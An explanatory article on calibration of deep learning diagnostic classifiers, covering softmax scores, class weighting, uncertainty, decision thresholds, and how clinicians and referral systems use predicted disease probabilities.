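# Calibration of deep learning classifiers in medical diagnosis

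## What a diagnostic network's confidence score means

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A diagnostic classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% chance of disease turn out to have the disease. Most recent classifiers for medical images, including chest X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal images, are deep neural networks. These are programs with many adjustable values, called parameters, which developers fit to images that have already been diagnosed. Along with its diagnosis, such a network outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.97 sometimes does correspond to a 97% chance that the diagnosis is correct, but nothing in the network's design guarantees this.

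### From a photograph to a score

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, is one of the leading causes of blindness among working-age people in developed countries. Clinics screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to classify these photographs as "healthy" or "diseased". Their software crops each photograph to a square, resizes it to 512 by 512 pixels and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of these layers slide small filters over the output of the previous layer. The network then outputs one number per diagnosis, called a logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and has no unit a doctor could use.

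A last step turns logits into scores. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the score for class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose one photograph produces a logit of 2.0 for "diseased" and −1.5 for "healthy". The exponentials are 7.39 and 0.22, so the score for "diseased" is 7.39 / 7.61, or 0.97. With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters (here 3.5), and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Many two-class networks therefore output a single logit. That logit is the logarithm of the odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease), so a logit of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1.

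Softmax ensures that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A network with random parameters would satisfy both conditions, so meeting them is no evidence that the scores match the frequency of disease in any group of patients.

### Disease probability and top-label confidence

"Confidence" can mean two different numbers. The disease probability is the score for "diseased", whichever diagnosis the network gives. The top-label confidence is the score for the highest-scoring class. For the photograph above, both are 0.97. If a patient's disease probability is 0.03, the network's diagnosis is "healthy" and the top-label confidence is again 0.97. In a two-class problem, the top-label confidence is never below 0.5.

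With more than two classes, a network's top label can be "no disease" even when its outputs make disease more likely than not. Leibig and colleagues also used a network that its developer had trained to grade retinopathy in five stages, and they added up its outputs to get a two-class score. If such a network gives 0.35 to "no retinopathy" and 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to the four stages of increasing severity, the top label is "no retinopathy", with a confidence of 0.35, but the probability of some retinopathy is 0.65. A clinic that acted on the label alone would send this patient home despite that 0.65 probability.

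### Calibration in patient counts

The standard definition in machine learning concerns top-label confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If only 70 are correct the network is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are correct it is underconfident.

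*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which applies to the score of each class separately. Among all patients given a disease probability of 0.30, for example, 30% must have the disease. A network can meet the first definition without meeting this one. Suppose a network calls 100 patients diseased and 100 healthy, all with a top-label confidence of 0.9, and that 80 of the "diseased" calls and all of the "healthy" calls are correct. Overall, 180 of the 200 calls are correct, which matches the confidence of 0.9. But only 80% of the patients given a disease probability of 0.9 have the disease, and none of those given a probability of 0.1 have it. The overall figure therefore doesn't help a doctor decide whether to treat a patient the network calls diseased.

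Both definitions describe groups of patients, so no single outcome can show that a score of 0.8 was wrong. Because scores vary continuously, hardly any two patients have exactly the same one, and anyone who checks calibration has to group patients with similar scores. The most common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over these groups.

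### The same ranking with different scores

Calibration is also separate from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank diseased patients above healthy ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scores without changing their order does not affect it.

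Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 270 have retinopathy, so the prevalence (the share of the tested population with the disease) is 27%. Two networks sort the patients into the same three groups but assign those groups different probabilities of disease.

| Patients in group | Diseased | Share diseased | Network A's score | Network B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
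| 200 | 160 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Both networks have an AUC of 0.88. Network A is perfectly calibrated, but Network B is overconfident in every group. Network B's top-label confidence averages 0.91, while 81% of its diagnoses are correct.

The difference matters when a clinic uses a threshold to make decisions. If it classifies every patient with a disease probability above 0.5 as diseased, network A flags only the last group. It catches 160 of the 270 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 59%, and clears 690 of the 730 healthy ones, a specificity of 95%. Network B also flags the middle group, which gives a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 78%. Lowering network A's threshold to 0.35 would produce the same decisions as network B's, so a clinic that only needs a yes or no can fix the problem by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't help a clinic that tells patients in the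 last group their probability of disease is 99%, because one in five of them is healthy.

Good calibration without discrimination is also of little use. A network that gave each of these 1,000 patients a disease probability of 0.27 would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

### Why longer training can make a network overconfident

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss is $-\log a$ for a diseased patient and $-\log(1-a)$ for a healthy one, where $a$ is the probability of disease that the network outputs. The average log-loss over the whole population is smallest exactly when every score equals the true probability, so a network that minimised this average would be calibrated.

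A real network trains on a finite set of images, and a large one can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. After that, training can still reduce the log-loss by making the logits more extreme. For a diseased training image, a logit of 2 gives a disease probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Raising the logit to 4 reduces the loss to 0.018, and raising it to 8 reduces it to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger logit always reduces it further, even though the diagnosis was already correct and there is no new information about the disease. Extreme logits do harm when the network misclassifies a new patient. If it gives a diseased patient a logit of −8, the loss is about 8, and the doctor sees a disease probability of 0.0003.

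Guo and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 2017 to explain why a newer network was more overconfident than an older one. They compared a small network of an older design (LeNet, 5 layers) with a much deeper one (ResNet, 110 layers) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one. Changes during training support their explanation. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the log-loss on the same images got worse because the network's confidence became a less accurate estimate of its chance of being right.

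In experiments by Guo and colleagues, calibration also worsened with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They said they could not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration. They also found that dividing all logits by one fitted number, a method they named temperature scaling, removed most of the calibration error on most of their datasets. This is consistent with the logits having grown too large.

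Overconfidence was a safe default assumption in 2017 but no longer is. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of web photographs in 1,000 categories. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (0.038). The newer networks had gone through extensive pretraining on other images and stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting). Medical datasets are usually smaller than ImageNet, have fewer classes and often contain far more healthy cases than diseased ones. On four biomedical image collections, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which are built from filters, were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, a pattern the ImageNet results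 did not suggest. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a network's age whether it will be overconfident or underconfident.

### How class weighting changes the prevalence behind a score

The other common source of wrong scores is class weighting, which developers choose deliberately. When a disease is rare, a network can achieve a low loss while neglecting the diseased cases, so developers often give those cases more weight. About 73% of the photographs in Leibig and colleagues' main set showed no retinopathy, and they divided each photograph's loss by the frequency of its class so that the two classes counted equally in total. If the two weights are scaled to add up to 1, each diseased photograph gets a weight of 0.73 and each healthy one gets 0.27.

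The effect on the scores follows from a short calculation. Take a group of patients whose true probability of disease is $\gamma$, and let $\beta$ be the weight on the diseased class. If the network reports $a$ for all of them, the average loss is

$$-\beta\gamma\log a-(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)\log(1-a).$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is smallest when

$$\frac{a}{1-a}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

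So even a perfectly trained network would output the true odds multiplied by $\beta/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.73$, this factor is 2.70. A true probability of 30% means odds of 0.43, which the factor raises to 1.16, or a probability of 54%. The network then classifies the patient as diseased despite a 70% chance that the patient is healthy. A true probability of 10% becomes 23%, and 70% becomes 86%.

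There is a more general way to see this, and it applies whenever prevalence changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with a given image has the disease are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an image is among diseased people than among healthy ones. If the prevalence changes and the likelihood ratio does not, then

**new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).**

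For the retinal photographs, the old prevalence odds are 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. Balanced weights make the classes count as if half the patients were diseased, which raises the prevalence odds to 1, and 1/0.37 is the same factor of 2.70. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the general rule that a classifier's probabilities depend on the class shares in its training data, or on the weights instead if the developer used a weighted loss. A score of 0.5 from the balanced network corresponds to a true probability of 27%, so "diseased" means "at higher risk than the average patient in the training set". That may be a sensible rule for screening, but it is a poor thing to tell a patient.

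Caplin and colleagues tested the formula on real images. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled as pneumonia, using weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 on the pneumonia class. The last is close to the weight used in CheXNet, a well-known pneumonia detector from 2017. Only the equally weighted networks produced calibrated scores. The others erred by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts, and inverting the formula brought their scores close to the observed pneumonia rates. At a weight of 0.99, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a 1% probability of pneumonia. Each score was an average over 80 trained networks, which the researchers think probably removed the overconfidence ordinarily found in a single network. A hospital that runs one network may therefore face both overconfidence and the distortion from weighting,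 and the formula corrects only the latter.

Duplicating diseased cases in the training set, or discarding healthy ones, changes the prevalence in the same way as weighting. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* studied such adjustments in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The adjustments did not improve the AUC, and they led to strong overestimates of the probability of the rarer outcome, especially when it was very rare. In the paper's example, overestimating the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant could send a patient to specialised surgery too soon. But neural networks trained on unbalanced data are often underconfident on the rare class and overconfident on the common one, according to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). So anyone interpreting a disease probability needs to know whether the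 developer reweighted or resampled the data, and by how much.

The prior-odds formula is older than deep learning. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives a procedure for classifiers whose training data misrepresent the real frequency of the classes, as in case-control studies, where researchers recruit patients and healthy controls in fixed numbers. The same procedure works when a classifier is moved to another population. For example, a calibrated score of 30% at a prevalence of 27% becomes 11% in a screening programme where 10% of people have the disease. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, makes the same correction by recovering each patient's likelihood ratio from the calibrated score and applying it to the local rate of resistance.

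The correction assumes that diseased patients look the same in both places, that healthy patients do too, and that only their proportions differ. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) states this assumption and notes that it excludes changes in how the disease appears and in how the images are taken. The assumption fails at a clinic that uses a different camera or whose patients arrive with more advanced retinopathy. The correction also doesn't fix a score that was already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that it leaves an error in the log-odds unchanged, although the error may look larger or smaller as a probability. For example, a network that doubles every patient's odds of disease reports 46% for a patient whose true probability is 30%. After correction to a prevalence of 10%, it reports 20% for the same patient, whose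 true probability is now 11%.

### Uncertainty in the image and uncertainty in the network

Suppose a network gives two retinal photographs the same disease probability of 0.5. The first is sharp and shows one faint red dot, which some ophthalmologists would grade as mild retinopathy and others as no disease. The second shows signs of disease that a specialist would recognize immediately, but the eye is of a kind that is rare in the training set.

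The doubt in the first case, called aleatoric uncertainty, is inherent in the image, so more training images would not remove it. Physicians disagree about the same picture, as Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, and the labels used to train networks reflect that disagreement. For an image like this, 0.5 may be the right score. The doubt in the second case, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data. The patient's diagnosis is definite, but the training images do not determine what the network should output. More images of such eyes would reduce the doubt.

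A disease probability of 0.5 can mean that the image is ambiguous or that the network's score depends heavily on which parameters training happened to produce. Ordinary training yields one set of parameters and therefore one score per image, although many other sets would have fitted the training images about as well. Leibig and colleagues estimated how much the scores from those alternatives differ with Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 100 times on the same photograph with randomly chosen units switched off. They took the average as the score and called the spread "model uncertainty", to distinguish it from the "prediction uncertainty" that the ordinary score expresses. If all 100 runs return about 0.5, the image is consistently scored as ambiguous. If half return 0.1 and half 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the model uncertainty is high. Among their retinal photographs, images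 with the same disease probability could have quite different model uncertainties.

Calibration does not distinguish borderline eyes from eyes unfamiliar to the network, because it compares scores with outcomes over a whole group. If the network gives a group of eyes a disease probability of 0.5 and half of them have the disease, the scores are calibrated whether the eyes are borderline, unfamiliar or a mixture. The useful next step differs between the two kinds. A second reader may diagnose an unfamiliar eye immediately. For a borderline eye, another opinion on the same photograph may only add to the disagreement, and the patient needs a further examination or a repeat photograph some months later.

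## What each clinical use requires of the score

A clinic can use a patient's predicted probability of disease in four main ways. It can act on everyone above a fixed threshold, show the number to a doctor, refer doubtful cases to a human reader, or clear the patients with the lowest scores without human reading. Not all of these uses need calibrated scores. Some well-known systems, especially in breast screening, rely instead on the order of the scores and on cut-offs that developers tuned on past cases.

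### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a doctor has to choose between recalling a patient for more tests and sending the patient home. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, model this kind of choice by giving a correct decision a cost of zero and each type of error a cost of its own. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, a recall costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and sending the patient home costs $p\,c_{FN}$. Recall is the cheaper choice when

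$$p > t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, $t$ is 1/20, or 0.05. Conversely, a clinic that acts once the risk reaches 20% has in effect decided that finding one diseased patient is worth four false alarms, as Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues explain in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

With a threshold of 0.05, the clinic should recall a patient whose true risk is 0.08. If the network gives this patient a score of 0.02, the clinic wrongly sends the patient home. Counting a false alarm as one unit, the expected cost of that decision is 0.08 × 19, or 1.52, while a recall would have cost 0.92. The bad score therefore costs 0.60 units. For any patient whose score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is

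$$|p-t|\,(c_{FP}+c_{FN}),$$

and for a patient on the right side it is zero, however inaccurate the score. An error of the same six percentage points does no harm to a patient with a true risk of 0.60 and a score of 0.54, because the clinic recalls that patient either way.

Small errors therefore matter only near $t$, but large errors can matter anywhere, and the loss is greater when they do. If a patient with a true risk of 0.60 gets a score of 0.01, the expected loss is equivalent to 11 false alarms.

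*Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that estimates the risk of gastrointestinal cancer in people with iron deficiency anaemia. The estimates were accurate up to about 17%, but a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of around 20%. About 92% of the patients had predicted risks below 17.5%. The others belonged in the very high-risk group whether their risk was 20% or 30%, so the overestimate didn't change their classification, though it would mislead a patient who asked for the number.

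The ratio of the costs in the formula is a judgement about what matters to patients, and it can differ from one patient to the next. Someone for whom a biopsy is dangerous should have a higher threshold than a healthy person with the same score. The more the threshold varies between patients, the wider the range over which the scores must be well calibrated.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues define four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. They had logistic regression with a few predictors in mind, but the definitions apply to any model that outputs a probability.

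| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the share of patients with the disease |
| Weak | The scores are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall |
| Moderate | Among patients with a given score, the share with the disease equals that score |
| Strong | The score equals the disease frequency for every combination of predictor values |

Mean calibration is easy to achieve. A network has it even if it overestimates the risk of half the patients and underestimates the rest by the same amount.

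Weak calibration depends on two numbers. To find them, a statistician fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the score $s$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{disease})}{1-P(\text{disease})}=a+b\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The slope $b$ should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. The intercept $a$, estimated separately with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means that the scores are too high on average. These two numbers can't describe every error. In one of the simulations by Van Calster and colleagues, the disease depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but the model used the raw value. On the data used to fit the model, the slope was 1 and the intercept was 0, but a flexible curve through the same data showed that the predicted risks were wrong.

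Most people mean moderate calibration when they say "calibration", and for a disease probability it is the class-by-class definition that Caplin and colleagues use. A moderately calibrated model can still give the same score to patients with different risks. A group with a score of 0.70 may include some patients with a true risk of 0.50 and others with a true risk of 0.90, provided that 70% of the group has the disease.

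Strong calibration rules this out, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. They simulated four predictors with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. With 10,000 patients to fit the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed frequencies for individual combinations still differed from the predictions. Agreement was near perfect only with 10 million patients for each step. In a network that classifies photographs, each image is in practice a unique combination of predictor values, so nobody can check strong calibration directly.

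Moderate calibration is enough to guarantee that using the scores does no harm on average. The standard measure here is net benefit,

$$\text{NB}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives among $N$ patients. The factor $t/(1-t)$ converts false alarms into missed diagnoses at the exchange rate that the threshold implies. A model is harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of acting on everyone or of acting on no one, since a clinic could follow either policy without a model.

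Van Calster and colleagues prove the guarantee in an appendix, and the idea fits in a few lines. Take the patients with a score of $r$. If the scores are moderately calibrated, a share $r$ of them has the disease, so acting on them adds

$$r-(1-r)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{r-t}{1-t}$$

to the net benefit per patient. This is positive when $r$ is above the threshold and negative when it is below. Acting on the patients above $t$ therefore beats acting on no one, and leaving out those below $t$ beats acting on everyone. Weak calibration gives no such guarantee.

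The two hypothetical networks from the previous section rank 1,000 patients identically, but network A is perfectly calibrated and network B is not. Suppose that a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, so that the threshold $t$ is 0.02. Network A gives the 600 lowest-ranked patients a disease probability of 0.05, so the clinic recalls everyone, for a net benefit of 0.255. Network B gives the same 600 patients a probability of 0.01, so the clinic sends them home, including 30 with the disease. The net benefit falls to 0.237, which is lower than the clinic would get by recalling everyone without a network, even though network B has an AUC of 0.88.

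### A yes or no at a fixed threshold

A yes-or-no test can require less of the score than the other three uses. If a clinic sets its threshold to give acceptable sensitivity and specificity in past patients with known diagnoses, the score does not have to meet any of the four levels of calibration. Moving the threshold makes up for distorted scores, as it did with networks A and B. The score must still discriminate, and future patients must resemble those used to choose the threshold.

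If a guideline or the cost formula sets the threshold at 5%, a score of 5% has to mean a risk of 5%, but the network may not need to be calibrated at other scores. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a risk score as calibrated at $r$ if a share $r$ of the patients with that score has the disease. If a network is calibrated at the threshold $t$, and higher scores always mean higher risk, every group of patients with the same score falls on the correct side of the threshold, even if scores such as 0.60 or 0.99 are miscalibrated.

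Two British models of cardiovascular risk show how an error at the treatment threshold changes the number of people treated. Neither is a neural network, but the arithmetic is the same. In a validation study on 2 million patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold, a 10-year risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, according to Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*. A buyer who compared only the AUCs would choose NICE Framingham for its slightly higher value and treat almost twice as many men. A higher threshold for NICE Framingham would reduce that number, but someone would first have to notice that the model needs one.

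### A probability shown to a clinician

When doctors see the score itself, the developer cannot know which threshold each will apply. One may order a biopsy at 10% and another at 30%, and both may discuss the figure with the patient. The scores therefore need moderate calibration over the whole range that doctors see. Strong calibration would be better, because a patient who hears "70%" takes it as a statement about their own case rather than about everyone with the same score.

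The largest gains from displayed scores come from *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler et al., 2020). The study recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed close-up photographs of pigmented lesions, choosing among seven diagnoses, some malignant and some benign. They diagnosed each image first on their own and then with one of four kinds of help: the network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, its single probability of malignancy, similar images with known diagnoses, or the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

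Raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the seven probabilities. That is about as accurate as the network alone, which was right on 76.9% of the images in a separate comparison. Experts improved only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis. The single probability of malignancy did not improve accuracy, probably because it helps little in choosing among seven diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it may still be useful for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to take a biopsy.

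These results may have depended only partly on the numerical values. Raters who changed their diagnosis mostly switched to the network's top diagnosis, and for those switches a ranked list might have worked nearly as well. But raters also switched more often when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the rater's. An overconfident network widens that gap and so leads more doctors to give up their own diagnosis, including when they were right.

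Tschandl and colleagues tested how misleading scores affected 155 raters. For some images, they rearranged the network's probabilities so that the highest one belonged to a random wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the real scores and a loss of 6.3% with the false ones, and raters at every level of experience were vulnerable. Recalibration can lower the scores of a network that is generally overconfident, but it can't identify which patients the network has confidently misdiagnosed.

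The displayed scores were plain softmax outputs, and the training loss weighted the seven classes by frequency. If the weights made rare and common classes count equally, as is usual, the scores happened to suit the experiment, in which each batch held four images of every diagnosis. They would suit a clinic much less well, because the network would give too little probability to ordinary moles, which made up 809 of the 1,412 test images, and too much to the rarer diagnoses. This follows from the class-weighting formula.

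Agarwal and colleagues found no average benefit from showing a network's probabilities to radiologists. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the network's disease probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They used a slider to give their own probability for each condition, then recommended for or against follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

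The network was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average, whereas giving them the clinical history did. The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the network's output, so they hadn't simply ignored it. Their diagnoses got better when the network was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. Extra information can't make decisions worse on average for a doctor who combines evidence correctly, so the radiologists must have been using the probabilities wrongly.

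Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the network's output too little weight compared with their own reading, which by itself would only have reduced the benefit. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray, and this can do harm. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 0.25. A shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, so a radiologist who sees it should estimate odds of 1, or 50%. The network detects the same shadow and also outputs 0.50, which is perfectly calibrated. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

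A displayed probability can mislead even when it is right. The doctor also has to know what it is based on, and the network's documentation could at least state whether the network used only the image or also the patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results. In the experiment, the radiologists were told that the network used only the X-ray and studied 50 examples of its output before starting, but this preparation was evidently not enough.

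The two studies differ in many ways, so calibration alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Tschandl and colleagues used seven mutually exclusive diagnoses and many inexperienced raters, who gained the most. Other skin studies mostly agree with theirs. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2024 meta-analysis, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which covers 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations. Sensitivity and specificity improved with algorithmic support, most of all among doctors who were not dermatologists.

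A randomised study from 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also found a benefit. Physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 65% of 120 simulated consultations without an AI assistant and in 75% of 140 with one. The study counted a consultation as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. An assistant can help physicians include the right disease in a short list even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

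Some systems combine the network's probability with the doctor's confidence automatically. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* tested a network designed to detect a missing corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain. For junior doctors, the final score was 0.7 times the network's probability plus 0.3 times the doctor's confidence. For senior doctors, the weights were equal. On external data, the senior doctors' accuracy rose from 96.8% alone to 98.1% with the network.

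A weighted average of the doctor's and the network's estimates depends directly on their numerical values. If a junior doctor puts the probability of an abnormality at 0.10 and the network reports 0.99, the combined score is 0.72. Had the network reported a correct 0.60, the combined score would have been 0.45, below a cut-off of 0.5, changing the diagnosis. The reader comparison used 50 normal and 50 abnormal cases. In routine scanning almost every fetus is normal, so a network calibrated for an even split would give far too many high scores.

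### Referral of uncertain cases

A referral system uses the network's diagnosis for cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a human expert. If the expert has time for a fixed share of cases, say 20%, the score only needs to rank cases by their chance of error. Calibration matters when the clinic uses the score to decide how many cases are worth referring.

The cost formula extends to this choice. Suppose that a human reading costs $R$ and, for simplicity, that the human is always right. Referral is the cheapest option when $R$ is below both $p\,c_{FN}$, the expected cost of sending the patient home, and $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, the expected cost of a recall. The clinic should therefore refer patients with

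$$\frac{R}{c_{FN}}<p<1-\frac{R}{c_{FP}}.$$

With a false alarm costing 1, a miss costing 19 and a human reading costing 0.2, the range runs from about 0.01 to 0.80.

That range is far from symmetric around 0.5, so it doesn't match the common shortcut of referring the cases with the lowest top-label confidence. In a two-class problem, those are the cases with disease probabilities closest to 0.5. The shortcut would leave a patient with a disease probability of 0.03 to the network, although the cost rule calls for a human reading because the expected cost of a miss is 0.57. It would refer a patient at 0.85 before this one, even though the clinic could recall the patient at 0.85 without a human reading.

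Researchers often rank cases by a measure of uncertainty other than the score. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, reviewed 30 studies and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method. One of these, a 2017 retinopathy study by Leibig and colleagues, tested referral on retinal photographs. Ranking by uncertainty works only to the extent that the errors are among the most uncertain cases.

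Referring low-confidence cases to a clinician catches errors only if the errors have low confidence, and often they do not. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, describe data on which a network gave many patients the wrong diagnosis with high confidence. They made referral part of the training, so that the network learns when to hand over a case, and added information about its uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, their method deferred 36% of patients and reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. Without the uncertainty information, it had to defer 69% to reach the same score.

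Doctors also make mistakes, so referring a case to one helps only if the doctor is more likely than the network to get it right. Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, took this into account when they trained networks to detect depression from hospital discharge notes. Several human experts had labelled each note, and they disagreed on about 10% of the notes. Popat and Ive predicted this disagreement for each case and combined it with the network's uncertainty, which gave better results than referral by the network's uncertainty alone.

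*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that learns directly from past cases in which ranges of an existing diagnostic network's score doctors were more often right than the network. For each past case, it needs the network's score, the doctors' opinion and the true diagnosis. For a new patient, it uses the score to decide whether to accept the network's diagnosis or leave the case to the normal clinical process.

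On British breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the standard process, in which two readers examine each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers than that process and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it lowered false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial networks, without missing more cases. These tests used past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical.

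CoDoC doesn't need scores that are already calibrated, because it in effect recalibrates them by learning from past outcomes how reliable the score is in each range. Squaring all the scores before training would change the boundaries of the ranges but not which patients fall in each. If the network's scores changed after training, for example because of a software update, the learned ranges would be wrong.

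Other groups have since built similar systems. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the network was better at detecting early scarring of the liver. A decision model that divided the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this way of dividing the work. They used the network's output to calculate the best arrangement for reading each chest X-ray. For most cases, this was either the network alone or a radiologist who did not see its output. Few cases went to a radiologist with the network's help, because radiologists made mistakes when combining its output with their own judgment. If they learned to combine the two correctly, shared reading would be best for many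 more cases.

### Automatic clearing of confident negatives

Clearing patients without human review saves the most work when a disease is rare, because nearly everyone is healthy. Mistakes are also the hardest to correct in this use, because nobody looks again at a patient the software has cleared, whereas a doctor may question a displayed probability and a referred patient gets a second look.

The scores that matter here are extremely small. In a hypothetical screening programme, 600 of 100,000 women have breast cancer. A network clears 60,000 of the women and misses 18 of the cancers, or 3%. The risk among the cleared women is 18 in 60,000, or 0.0003. If their scores averaged 0.003, the programme would expect 180 missed cancers and might reject a safe system. If the scores averaged 0.00003, it would expect about two. A calibration check that puts all scores between 0 and 0.1 into one group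 would not reveal either error.

A low rate of disease among cleared patients does not by itself show that the software works. If the programme cleared 60,000 women at random, 99.4% would be free of cancer, but 360 of the 600 cancers would be missed. The share of all cancers that the software clears is therefore a more useful measure, and a programme can calculate it from past cases. When a programme uses that share to choose its cut-off, only the ranking of the scores matters. The scores must also be moderately calibrated at the low end of the scale if the programme uses them to predict how many cancers it will miss or to tell cleared women their remaining risk.

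A score that ranks women well and is moderately calibrated can still fail some subgroups. The cleared women may have an average risk of 0.0003 while those with dense breast tissue, in which tumours are harder to see, have a risk several times higher. This use therefore requires checks within subgroups, a standard between moderate and strong calibration. Van Calster and colleagues warn that subgroups soon become too small for reliable results as they are divided further. With only 18 missed cancers in 60,000 women, very few divisions are possible before this happens.

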